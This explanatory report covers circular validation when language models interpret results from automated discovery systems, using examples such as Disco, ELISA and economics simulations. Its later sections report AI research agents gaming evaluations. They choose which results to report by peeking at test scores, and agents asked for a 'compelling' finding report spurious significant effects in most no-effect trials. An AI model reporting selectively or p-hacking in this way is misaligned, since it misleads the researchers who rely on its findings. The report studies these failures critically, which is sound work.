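# Circular validation when a language model interprets the results of an automated analysis

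## How an automated analysis passes its results to a language model

Automated discovery systems search a dataset for regularities without a researcher having to propose one first. An agronomist or a physician uploads a table, names the outcome of interest and gets back a list of findings. In many recent systems, a language model (a program like ChatGPT or Claude that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text) then explains in ordinary prose why the findings might hold, whether anyone has reported them before and what a reader could do about them.

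In this report, the *engine* is the automated analysis that searches the data. It may be a trained predictive model, a statistical search, or an agent that writes its own analysis code. A *pattern* is a regularity that the engine reports, such as a subgroup of patients in whom a disease is unusually common. The *interpreter* is the language model that receives the engine's output. An *interpretation* is the interpreter's statement of why a pattern holds or what it implies, which always goes beyond the numbers in the pattern.

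That extra content can lead to circular validation. An interpretation can seem to confirm a pattern even though it relies on the same data, background knowledge or model that produced the pattern. A validation is circular when it depends on the claim's source in a way that would probably let it pass even if the claim were false. Detecting this requires knowing who made each decision, and when, between the raw table and the published sentence.

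### The table and its preparation

The Discovery Engine, made by the London company Leap Laboratories and now sold as Disco, is a good example because the company has described most of its stages. *The Discovery Engine* (2025), the paper on the system, describes it as a general-purpose tool that fits a deep learning model to any dataset and then uses interpretability techniques to work out what relationships the model has learned.

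Leap Laboratories' instructions for AI agents, *discovery-engine*, include part of a result from a crop-yield analysis, which the company calls a truncated real response. The journal references break off partway through their identifiers, so the sample is more useful for showing the format than as a source on agronomy. The table has 5,012 rows, and its columns include humidity, wind speed, soil nitrogen and type of irrigation. The outcome is yield, which averages 6.5 tonnes per hectare.

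Before the engine starts, the user decides which column to explain and which columns to leave out. Leap Laboratories calls the second decision the most important step for getting meaningful results. In a database of adverse drug reactions, for example, "death" predicts "serious" because death is part of the definition of a serious reaction. Statistical testing can't catch this problem, because the pattern would hold in every new dataset despite being worthless as a discovery.

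The software then cleans the table. According to *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025), it automatically rescales numbers, encodes categories, fills in missing values and removes duplicates and outliers, using rules of thumb that depend on the data's statistical profile. The highest yield in the crop table is 14.3 tonnes, more than twice the average, and a rule for outliers has to treat such a row as either an error or a result. A column of months from 1 to 12 can be treated as a quantity, which lets the engine report a range such as May to August, or as twelve unrelated labels. The next stage receives a table with these choices already built in.

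### The engine and the rows it does not learn from

The engine now tries several types of predictive model, including neural networks and combinations of decision trees, tunes their settings and keeps the one that performs best. A flexible model can do well at this by memorising the table, which is called overfitting. The usual guard is to split the rows into training data, from which the model learns, and held-out data, which is kept back to test it. Suppose an analyst trains a model on 4,000 of the crop rows and sets 1,012 aside. If its predictions are off by half a tonne on the 4,000 and by three tonnes on the rest, it has learned the details of those particular fields but little that applies to others. Foxabbott and colleagues use this kind of hold-out check to detect overfitting.

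A holdout requires more than splitting the rows, which is the easy part. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, calls a holdout "a promise about unavailable information". Researchers must not use the final evidence to fit the model or to choose the features, thresholds, exclusions or story. Meiklejohn's own audio project at first let information leak across the split. Each row held a pair of performances, and no pair appeared on both sides, but the same performance could appear in a training pair with one partner and in a held-out pair with another. A crop table can have the same problem if one field has rows for two seasons and the split separates them.

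Foxabbott and colleagues also exclude pre-trained models from the engine, so that everything it finds comes from the input data alone and not from what a model learned elsewhere. The interpreter, however, is a pre-trained model. For checking such methods more generally, Leap Labs' *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence* recommends repeating an analysis on different subsets of the data and with different models. Ideally, the researcher first runs the whole method on synthetic data where the right answer is known.

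### From a trained model to a pattern

A model can predict yield well without giving people a finding they can read, so the next stage extracts patterns. Foxabbott and colleagues define a pattern as a set of conditions on some of the features that implies something interesting about the outcome: a higher or lower average, a higher chance of belonging to some class, or a change in spread. The leading pattern in the crop sample has two conditions, humidity between 72 and 89 per cent and wind below 12 kilometres per hour. Yield averages 8.7 tonnes in the 847 rows that meet both, 34 per cent above the average for the table.

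Foxabbott and colleagues sort patterns into two classes. "Discoveries" have strong empirical support, "validated using the available data". "Hypotheses" are patterns the model extrapolates from the data, meant to suggest further research. The distinction matters because a trained model will produce a prediction for any combination of humidity and wind, including combinations that almost no real field has had.

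Support here means a small p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. For example, the probability of nine or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is 11 in 1,024, so getting nine heads gives a p-value of about 0.011. People often misread this as the probability that the coin is fair. In one of the 2025 examples, Foxabbott and colleagues tested whether hepatitis C was more common among patients with a high level of one liver enzyme and a particular middling level of another than in the dataset as a whole.

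The false positive rate is the share of cases without a real effect in which an analysis reports one. Metabolon, a laboratory analysis company, explains to its customers that an analyst who runs a single test and counts a p-value below 0.05 as success has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. An engine runs many tests, and if it tries 200 conditions unrelated to yield, about ten will pass anyway. *A tutorial on statistically sound pattern discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2018) calls such results false discoveries, meaning that they are present in the sample but absent from the wider population it came from.

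The standard remedy is to adjust the p-values to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. JMP's *Statistical Details for the Response Screening Platform* describes the usual procedure. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests and multiplied by 0.05. It then finds the largest p-value at or under its limit and accepts that one and every smaller one. For example, five patterns with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60 have limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first three are accepted. The fourth would have counted as significant on its own, but it exceeds its limit of 0.04.

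It is unclear which rows these tests used in 2025. The hold-out check that Foxabbott and colleagues describe applies to the predictive model, and "the available data" could include the rows in which the engine found the pattern. Testing a pattern on those same rows can badly inflate false positives. Leap Laboratories' current documentation is clearer, defining the reported figure as an "FDR-adjusted p-value on hold-out data", where FDR stands for false discovery rate. In the product description on Project Awesome's *Disco*, the company makes the modest and roughly accurate claim that the hold-out check "increases the chance of generalisation".

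For the humidity pattern, the raw p-value is 0.0004 and the adjusted p-value is 0.003. The result has no field for the number of candidate patterns the engine tested or the number of held-out rows used to calculate the p-value, both of which a sceptical reader would want. It does include the number of matching rows, but that count (847, or 16.9 per cent of the table) covers the entire table, including the rows the engine searched, so it doesn't help.

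### What the language model receives and what it adds

In the 2025 design, the language model comes last and writes summaries that place each validated pattern in the scientific literature. Foxabbott and colleagues state that language models work "only after patterns are empirically validated". This rule is sensible because, if the conditions and the p-value are final before the model receives them, the model's prior reading cannot change the pattern to fit a familiar story. However, the rule protects only the pattern, and no later stage tests the summaries.

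The product no longer strictly follows the rule that the language model is used only after the analysis. *Disco Python SDK*, Leap Laboratories' documentation for programmers, describes a setting that turns language models on or off. Turning them on adds explanations and "smarter pre-processing", and they are always on in free public runs. With them off, the software may mistake a column of months for a set of labels, and it gives generic names to groups of text values. So in a public run, the language model's background knowledge affects the table before the engine analyzes it. This influence looks small, because choosing a column's type is very different from choosing a pattern.

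The same setting affects the label on each pattern, which is either "novel" or "confirmatory". The company's instructions for agents define "confirmatory" as validating a known finding. But when the language models are off, the software doesn't check the literature and labels every pattern "confirmatory" by default, without citations. Anyone who received such a table without knowing the setting would think the patterns had been checked against earlier research and agreed with it.

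With the language models on, the humidity pattern is labelled "novel". According to the accompanying explanation, earlier studies treat humidity and wind as separate predictors, and nobody has reported an interaction in which low wind "amplifies the benefit of high humidity". The summary at the top contains stronger claims, that the interaction is the "strongest driver" of yield and that it "produces" a 34 per cent increase.

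In the data, calm, humid fields yielded more than the average field. The summary adds two claims to that result. The first is that low wind amplifies an effect, which could only be shown by comparing calm humid fields with windy humid ones. The test that Foxabbott and colleagues used in 2025 compares the subgroup with the whole dataset. The second claim is about cause, made by the words "driver" and "produces", but calm humid fields may simply have had better soil. The summary gives the p-value of 0.003 alongside both claims, although it applies only to the difference between the subgroup and the whole dataset.

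The company expects many users to reach Disco through an AI assistant, which acts as a second interpreter of the results. It instructs the assistant to explain what each pattern means in the user's field and to discuss practical implications. The assistant must not invent patterns, and it must repeat the supplied descriptions word for word. On free accounts, some patterns are hidden behind a paywall, so the assistant may be explaining only a selection. The finished record it receives includes the novelty verdict and the summary, so it is hardly surprising if the assistant agrees with the summary.

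### The published claim

The last decisions are which patterns to announce and how to word them. Public runs go straight into Leap Laboratories' online gallery. The company also publicizes findings elsewhere. Its listing for a conference talk announces a combination of genotype and nutrients that "dramatically improves root structures" in plants, and "strong evidence disproving a foundational assumption" in meteorology. A talk listing is an advertisement, so readers don't expect a methods section, but without the conditions, row counts and p-values they have only the interpretation to go on.

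The likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should change a reader's confidence in a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an agronomist plans a trial on new fields, and the trial would succeed 80 per cent of the time if the humidity pattern is real and 5 per cent of the time if it is a fluke. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 5, or 16. Someone who had put the odds that the pattern is real at 1 to 4 would multiply them by 16 to get 4 to 1, which raises the probability from 20 per cent to 80 per cent. Now suppose the test is whether a language model can write a convincing explanation, and it does so for 95 out of 100 real patterns and 95 out of 100 flukes. The ratio is 1, so a convincing explanation leaves the odds unchanged. The 95s are invented for this example, and one would have to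 measure how closely they match the behaviour of actual models.

### Other ways to divide the work

Not every system puts a statistical gate in front of the interpreter. ELISA, which Coser (2026), in *ELISA*, built for single-cell genomics, takes data on which genes are active in individual cells, grouped into clusters by cell type. The user types a question. The software retrieves the clusters that match, scores biological pathways and possible signals between cells, and passes the results to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. In "discovery mode" the prompt asks for four things:

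- evidence from the dataset
- established biology
- an analysis of where the two match and where they conflict
- candidate new hypotheses, in probabilistic language

Separating these is better than combining them in one paragraph. The prompt also includes instructions to avoid outside literature and causal claims, which are hard to reconcile with the request for established biology. Coser gives the model no papers to consult and acknowledges that the model retains general biological knowledge from training. The established biology therefore has to come from the model's memory, and the same model then judges how well the data agree with it.

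ELISA also trims the evidence to fit the language model's limits. It sends about five genes per cluster, ten pathway scores and twenty interactions, and favours the strongest effects, so weak or contrary results are the most likely to be left out.

The user's question can also give the language model information. Coser lists a signal between two proteins, CALR and LRP1, as a candidate discovery that the original study of cystic fibrosis airways had not emphasised. Yet one of its benchmark questions, which it derived from the same study's findings, is about the "CALR LRP1 interaction between T cells and macrophages". If discovery mode ran on questions like that one, the user had already supplied the finding.

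In a third arrangement, a single language model agent proposes a question, writes the code, reads the output, decides whether the result is worth pursuing and writes it up. AutoDiscovery, from the research institute Ai2, comes close to this. The AI Economy's *Ai2’s AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data* contrasts AutoDiscovery, which looks at the data and sets its own goal, with the institute's earlier DataVoyager, which needs a goal from the user.

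In the Discovery Engine, one component passes a record with conditions and a p-value to another, so an auditor can check what information each component had at that point. An agent that chooses the question, the exclusions and the test in one continuous session has no natural handover point, and its expectations carry over from each choice to the next. It can drop an analysis with uninteresting results before anyone sees them and try another. Unless its designers make it commit to a claim before it looks at the remaining data, an auditor has to work out from the logs when it began forming its explanation, which may have been before the analysis started.

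## What makes a validation circular

After working out who knew what, and when, an auditor still has to decide which checks on a claim count as evidence. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) defines a circular analysis as one that gives a model a test it will nearly always pass, then treats the pass as a reason to believe the model. In the philosophy of statistics, by contrast, *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) counts data as evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false.

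The likelihood ratio turns both ideas into a number. For any check, with the bar read as "given that":

likelihood ratio = P(check passes | claim is true) ÷ P(check passes | claim is false)

A check is circular when a false claim passes because the check draws on the same data, knowledge or model that produced the claim. Such a check nearly always passes a false claim, so the ratio of the two probabilities is near 1. But a ratio near 1 doesn't by itself make a check circular. If an agronomist tosses a coin to decide whether to believe the humidity pattern, the ratio is exactly 1 and the check is useless, but it isn't circular because the coin toss doesn't depend on whatever produced the claim.

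Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, attribute nearly all the trouble to the fraction's denominator, which is how often false claims look convincing. True claims usually look convincing, so the numerator is close to 1 and varies little. They concede that this does not hold in fields such as psychology, where many studies are too small to detect real effects reliably.

Mayo has a serious objection to relying on likelihood ratios. The usual calculation compares how probable the data are under two fixed hypotheses, and the result is the same whether the researcher stated the hypothesis in advance or built it to fit the data. Some hypothesis always fits perfectly, such as the hypothesis that things had to turn out exactly as they did.

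Calculating the ratio for the whole procedure, including the search, avoids this problem. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's example, an analysis passes 90 per cent of the time when the effect is present and 2 per cent of the time when it is absent, for a ratio of 45. If someone runs 20 such analyses and reports the best, the chance that at least one passes when there is no effect is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent, and the ratio drops to 2.7. The reported analysis is the same, but the result to explain is now that at least one of 20 passed. Mayo's own proposal is to report both the ratio and how severely the procedure tested the claim. Both approaches require an auditor to know how often the procedure passes false claims.

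### Data, knowledge and judges

Data reuse means testing a pattern on the data that suggested it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who measure how fast a group of neurons fires before and after some manipulation, and find no overall difference. They notice that some neurons sped up and others slowed down, so they split the group by its starting activity and get a significant result. The same thing would happen with a few hundred dice. If you roll them and split them by result, the ones showing 1, 2 or 3 average about 2, and the rest average about 5. If you roll them all again, both groups average about 3.5. The first roll both determined the groups and supplied the baseline, so the "effect" had to appear.

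Knowledge reuse means confirming a claim with the same knowledge that shaped it. Suppose a language model screens 200 candidate patterns and keeps the 20 that best fit the crop literature in its training data. Those 20 will agree with the literature because the model selected them for that, and they would agree just as well if all 20 were flukes.

Rubinov describes a related form, in which researchers test a new idea against a comparison that leaves out what everyone already knows. The deliberately silly example is "cosmicity", a system's resemblance to the universe. Brains have high cosmicity because, like the universe, they contain billions of nested elements spread through space. Cosmicity will always look important against a model that omits the brain's known structure, even though it only redescribes that structure. Similarly, if the calm, humid fields turn out to be mostly the irrigated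 ones, comparing them with the whole table would only show the effects of irrigation again. It would be better to compare them with other irrigated fields. Rubinov estimates that this problem affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over about a decade.

Judge reuse means letting a model grade its own interpretation. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes the complete version, in which one model writes the code, chooses the metric, creates the test and interprets the result. The paper warns that this loop can become self-confirming.

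Kamitani and Shirakawa report a narrower case from their group's reanalysis of work on reconstructing what people see from their brain activity. The reconstruction method built each picture to match features from CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers. When the pictures were judged by those same features, they matched the right image rather than a wrong one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did little better than chance when judged by their pixels, so the 75 per cent mostly reflected the use of the same features to build and judge the pictures.

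A judge of this kind can't help because information about the fields reaches its verdict only through the table, the pattern and the interpretation, in that order. Each step can lose information about the fields, but none can add any (the data-processing inequality). A judge adds evidence only if it brings in something from outside that chain, such as a new measurement. How much outside information a second language model brings depends on what it shares with the first.

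Designers can also limit what the judge checks. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a system that uses language models to write test questions for other language models, restricts its verifier to shallow checks such as relevance and ambiguity. It also assigns crucial roles to different model families. Limiting the checks seems more dependable, because a verifier that never checks correctness can't wrongly confirm it.

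### One hundred patterns

Suppose an engine reports 100 patterns, of which 20 are real. The interpreter finds a convincing story for 95 per cent of the real ones and 90 per cent of the false ones. Separately, researchers try to replicate every pattern on fresh data. As in the agronomist's trial on new fields, their tests have 80 per cent power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and a 5 per cent false positive rate.

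All these rates are assumptions. Both story rates come from Kamitani and Shirakawa, who use them to illustrate how little a realistic-looking brain reconstruction proves. The replication rates are common targets in study design. Experiments that feed noise to language models give measured rates, which vary.

| Check | Real patterns that pass (of 20) | False patterns that pass (of 80) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing pattern is real |
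|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing story | 19 | 72 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Replication on fresh data | 16 | 4 | 16 | 80% |

Before any check, a pattern had a 20 per cent chance of being real. A convincing story adds about one percentage point.

The reader would learn more from a missing story than from a story. The interpreter fails to explain nine patterns, of which one is real, so the chance that an unexplained pattern is real falls from 20 to 11 per cent. This information is lost if the prompt requires an explanation for every pattern.

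Adding more stories doesn't help much either. Matching one replication would take 52 independent stories, and stories from one model about one table are far from independent. By Kamitani and Shirakawa's formula, *n* results with a correlation of *r* between them are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, no number of stories is equivalent to more than ten independent ones. Ten independent stories would bring the chance to roughly 30 per cent. The formula assumes well-behaved numerical measurements, so it gives only a rough idea for stories.

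The 80 per cent figure depends on how many of the 100 patterns were real to begin with. If only 5 were, a successful replication would raise the chance that a pattern is real to 46 per cent. More importantly, the figure is the chance that the pattern is real, not that the interpretation is correct. If calm, humid fields yield more because they have better soil, the pattern will replicate on new fields where the calm, humid ones also have better soil, even though the explanation about wind amplifying humidity is wrong.

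Mayo warns about the general form of this mistake with an example about swans. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90 per cent of swans are white" over that claim by an infinite ratio. But the same swan does almost nothing to rule out 30 or 60 per cent. The denominator of the ratio has to cover every serious way the claim could be false. For an interpretation, that includes rival explanations of a real pattern.

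### Errors that resemble circularity

Overfitting is a fault in a model, whereas circularity is a fault in how a result is checked. If an overfitted crop model is tested on new fields and fails, the validation has worked. A finding can also be worthless without being overfitted. In the drug-reaction database, "death" predicts "serious" in new rows as well as old ones, so testing on new rows wouldn't expose the problem. Rubinov makes the same distinction between circular analyses of noise, which lead to findings that don't replicate, and circular analyses of knowledge, which lead to findings that can replicate but add nothing.

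Data leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model before the test, as when Meiklejohn's split put the same audio performance in both the training and test data. It is one way data gets reused, often by accident. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that it needs a different remedy from cherry-picking. Adjusting p-values for the number of tests can correct for twenty honest attempts, but it can't repair a test whose answers were already in the training data. Judge reuse can happen without leakage, because engineers can keep the held-out rows completely separate and still let the language model grade its own explanation.

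Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with you and to scrutinize it less when you find it. It often leads to circular checks, but a researcher who badly wants a drug to work can still run a blinded trial that the drug may fail. Circular checks also happen without bias, for example when a researcher with no stake in the outcome tests a pattern on the same rows that suggested it. Mayo says explicitly that sincerely trying to find flaws isn't enough. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers can innocently go wrong by alternating for months between preliminary plots and preliminary statistics until they lose track of which came first.

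HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", is the psychologist Norbert Kerr's term for presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as though it had come before them. An interpreter forms all its hypotheses after the results, which does no harm if they are labelled as such. An interpretation becomes circular when someone cites the same results as a successful test of it. Preregistration, in which researchers fix the hypothesis and analysis before seeing the data, guards against HARKing but not against a grader that shares the author's blind spots.

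### Hard cases

Using the same data twice isn't always circular. *Model-Selection Theory* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) discusses a climate study that compared two models of the rise in humidity near the Earth's surface between 1973 and 2003, one with both human and natural influences and one with only natural influences. The climate researchers used the humidity record to set the strength of each influence, then used it again to argue that the human influence was necessary.

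The data could have counted against a human influence, even though this use of them looks like double dipping. The estimate for that influence could have been indistinguishable from zero, but it wasn't. The natural-only model was also tuned to the data, and no setting of it fitted satisfactorily. Steele and Werndl conclude that a general ban on using data both to tune a model and to support it is too crude.

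Mayo, who rejects the Bayesian account of evidence, also thinks some double use of data is harmless. An example on the blog Error Statistics is a forensic laboratory, which can use the same DNA both to find a suspect and to justify the identification, because the procedure would rarely pick out the wrong person. Mayo contrasts this with the case of someone who searches many factors and reports only the impressive correlations, and who will probably report a false one.

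Cross-validation is also less circular than it looks. An analyst splits the crop table into five parts, trains a model on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. The analyst uses every row for both training and testing, but never tests a model on rows it was trained on, so a model that had merely memorised its rows would do badly. Steele and Werndl, in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, argue that the method upholds part of the intuition that tuning and testing need separate data. It becomes circular if the analyst uses the whole table to pick the humidity and wind limits before splitting it. Even done properly, cross-validation tests the engine's predictions but not the interpretation, because the predictions will succeed in all five parts even if soil is the real cause.

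A check that every statement matches the recorded output is harder to classify. Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, built one for payment fraud. A predictive model gives each transaction a risk score, and a language model explains why the score differs from those of similar transactions. Ordinary software finds up to ten similar past transactions whose scores differ by at least 0.2. It then calculates SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features behind it, and gives each key piece of evidence an ID. The language model writes a diagnosis that cites the IDs, and a rule-based validator checks the format, the citations and certain labels. If the diagnosis fails, the language model gets one more attempt.

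Dou and Cao ran this workflow three times on each of 300 transactions from a simulated dataset, and all 900 diagnoses passed. They say the validator checks "consistency with the recorded evidence rather than business correctness". It does test whether the text matches the record, and in a separate trial it rejected deliberately faulty diagnoses. But a pass here is no evidence that a diagnosis is right, since any wrong diagnoses among the 900 passed too. Treating the pass as proof of correctness would be circular, because the diagnosis came from the same record that the validator used to check it.

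The comparison group doesn't settle the question either. Dou and Cao gave the same language model the same files and request without the workflow. Only 16 of the 900 runs in this group chose comparison transactions that met the criteria, and none supplied evidence IDs. But Dou and Cao hadn't told the unguided model about the 0.2 gap or the IDs, so much of the difference is due to which runs received the instructions.

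The unguided model compared a transaction that scored 0.93 with others that scored about the same, and named the transaction amount as the strongest factor. The controlled workflow compared it with transactions whose scores averaged 0.38, and named the customer's one-day and seven-day averages. The second answer fits the question better. One way to test whether it is correct is to change those averages, run the scoring model again and see whether the gap in scores closes. Dou and Cao mention counterfactual explanations, which work in a similar way, as a possible extension.

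### Counting prior knowledge once

A defender of these systems might reply that a language model's background knowledge should count because all scientific inference relies on prior belief. Researchers, for example, rightly demand more evidence for a pattern that contradicts established plant physiology than for one that fits it.

A pattern's plausibility should count only once. Under Bayes' theorem, an agronomist's knowledge of plants belongs in the odds before a check, which are then multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that these prior odds matter, and note that a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. An impressive explanation of a plausible pattern can therefore feel like confirmation even when it adds nothing to the pattern's prior plausibility.

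Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that double-counting can be legitimate. In a Bayesian calculation, the same observations can both tune a model and support it, because they are used only once, to update the probabilities of all versions of the model together. But they caution that evidence already used to set the prior probabilities can't be used again to update them.

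Suppose the agronomist starts with odds of 1 to 16 that the humidity pattern is real. Earlier papers on humidity and wind multiply those odds by four, to 1 to 4, or a probability of 20 per cent. The interpreter then writes a paragraph based on the same papers, and the agronomist mistakes it for new evidence and multiplies by four again. The odds are now even, so the probability has risen from 20 to 50 per cent although nobody has learned anything new about the field.

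An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and discount a finding twice. Suppose an engine tries 200 conditions, each equally likely in advance to be the real one, and the data favour the winner over chance by 300 to 1 and give the others almost no support. The analyst can divide the prior odds that one of the conditions is real by 200, then multiply by the winner's 300. Or the analyst can keep the prior odds for the whole group and average the support over all 200 conditions, which gives 1.5. Both methods multiply the original odds by 1.5, and Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that they are two ways of making the same correction. An analyst who applied both would discount good evidence too heavily.

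It helps if the agronomist writes down the odds, and the papers they are based on, before reading the interpretation. If the interpreter then cites a relevant field trial that the agronomist had never seen, the agronomist should revise the odds, but not again if a second assistant cites the same trial.

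## Testing a pattern on the data that suggested it

Neuroscientists ran into data reuse early because one brain recording covers thousands of places and moments where an effect might appear. In 2009 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned them against it, calling it "double dipping". *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early study of brain waves whose researchers wrote that "Time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves". They had picked moments when two curves differed, then tested whether the curves differed at those moments.

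There can be a good reason to choose what to test after looking at the data. Brain responses vary from one experiment to the next, so a time window copied from earlier studies can miss a real effect, as Bowman, Brooks and colleagues point out in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (2020). The same reason applies to automated engines. Nobody knew beforehand that humidity between 72 and 89 per cent would be the interesting range in the crop table, and people use an engine to find such ranges. But *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* counts subgrouping, binning and the removal of outliers as double dipping whenever the rule for doing them depends on the outcome, and an engine that searches for subgroups with high yields is designed to select them by outcome.

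Double dipping can happen with a single test. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths" in 2013. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu explain in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) that a single reported analysis stands for a larger set of analyses that the researcher would have run if the data had looked different. Suppose an agronomist plots the crop data, notices a bump among the calm, humid fields and runs one test on them. If the bump had appeared among dry, windy fields, the agronomist would have tested those instead. The p-value has to allow for both possibilities, even though the agronomist ran only one test.

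### How a search turns noise into a small p-value

Suppose nothing in the crop table is related to yield. Field yields average 6.5 tonnes with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, and the engine checks 1,000 subgroups of 50 fields each. The average of 50 fields has a typical error of 2 ÷ √50, or 0.28 tonnes, so nearly all the subgroup averages are within 0.6 tonnes of 6.5. The highest of the 1,000 is typically about 0.9 tonnes above 6.5.

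The engine then tests that subgroup by comparing the difference of 0.9 tonnes with the typical error of 0.28, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. This would be correct if somebody had named the subgroup before seeing the yields. It is badly wrong for the best of 1,000 subgroups, because roughly half of all searches through pure noise will turn up one at least that good. The estimate of 7.4 tonnes is also too high, because the engine picked those 50 fields for having yielded well by chance, and next season they would average 6.5 again.

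A search of a thousand subgroups is small. If a table has ten numerical columns and the engine cuts each into ten bands, each column has 54 possible runs of neighbouring bands that don't cover the whole column. Combining runs from two different columns gives about 131,000 subgroups. Because these overlap heavily, they are equivalent to fewer independent tests, but still far more than a reader would guess from a sentence about humidity and wind.

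Varying the model or the coding has the same effect. The engine can use yield or its logarithm, keep or drop the field with 14.3 tonnes, and treat months as numbers or categories. Each version adds another chance of finding a spurious pattern, though a smaller one than a new subgroup would, because the versions share most of their data. *Lessons from a catalogue* describes the familiar result, in which a p-value falls from 0.06 to 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold.

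### What the interpreter can't see

The language model receives the subgroup's conditions, the size of the difference and the p-value. All three can be the same whether someone named the subgroup in advance or the analysis engine selected it as the best of 131,000 candidates. The record of the other candidates would distinguish the two cases, but it stays in the engine, so even a better language model couldn't tell them apart.

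In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested something close to this on two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan, run and write up machine-learning studies on their own. To find out whether the systems used test data to choose which results to report, the researchers took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on the training data, the validation data (meant for choosing between models) and the test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that didn't use the test data to choose would still have picked that experiment.

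Over 200 trials, how often Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment fell from 78.5 to 43.5 per cent after the reversal. The AI Scientist v2 changed more, going from never picking the bottom-ranked experiment to picking it 49 per cent of the time. Both systems were therefore using the test scores to decide what to report, so the scores no longer measured how well the method would do on new data.

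Luo and colleagues tested whether a reader could detect this kind of selective reporting by giving another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects, half of which had it. Working from the paper alone, the model flagged 32 per cent of the projects with selective reporting and 25 per cent of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 67 and 27 per cent, a ratio of 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, and a newer one would probably make better use of the logs, but it would still have trouble finding discarded runs in a paper that doesn't mention them.

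### Agents let loose on experiments with no effect

How often a search produces a false finding depends heavily on how much the agent can change. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave their agents little freedom. They built experiments from real databases of Formula 1 results, classified advertisements, Amazon products and beer reviews, and used a coin toss to decide whether each driver, product or user received a treatment that did nothing. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. A model could change only which facts from before the experiment the analysis adjusted for, such as how many ratings a user had given. It had ten rounds, saw the estimated effect and p-value of each version, and then told a product team whether the effect was significant.

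The models reported an effect in 9.6 to 12.5 per cent of the experiments, depending on the model, when the nominal rate was 5 per cent. Searching explains only part of the excess, because the models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, already gave false positives 7.5 per cent of the time. With searching, the average was 11.1 per cent, an increase of 3.6 percentage points.

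He and colleagues then changed only the order of events. They split each experiment into ten batches and made the model fix its analysis of each batch before they revealed that batch's outcomes. The model could apply what it learned from the results only to later batches, and the final estimate averaged all ten. The false positive rate was 5.4 to 7.9 per cent, about the same as with no search. When the researchers reran the analyses proposed under this rule on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose again to 8.8 to 12.1 per cent. The proposals were the same, so the lower rate must have come from fixing each analysis before revealing the outcomes.

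The rule works because, once the analysis of a batch is final, only the coin toss that assigns the treatment is left to chance. Errors in the adjustment then cancel out on average, however the model arrived at it. This guarantee requires random assignment with known probabilities. The crop table doesn't have that, because humidity wasn't randomly assigned to the fields.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave the agents far more freedom. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect. The agent could choose among nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured at 6 and 12 months. It could also restrict the sample and choose the details of the regression. They prompted the agent to produce a "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged it to explore.

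GPT-6-Luna, the model used most, reported a p-value below 0.05 in 97 of the 99 trials in which its code ran. The figure was 88 per cent for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Testing 18 outcomes would be enough to explain much of this. If the outcomes were independent, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance in 60 per cent of trials, before the agent tried any subgroups.

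GPT-6-Luna did much the same with real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published economics studies and either shuffled who had received the treatment or added a treatment that never happened. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 per cent of 102 such datasets.

The regressions themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' finished code on thousands of new simulated trials with no effect, it gave false positives 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of the time, as it should. A reviewer could have checked every line of that code and found no fault. The agents had been asked for a finding, and an agent given one specified hypothesis to test would presumably do better. But a discovery engine is also asked for a finding.

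### One dataset, many answers

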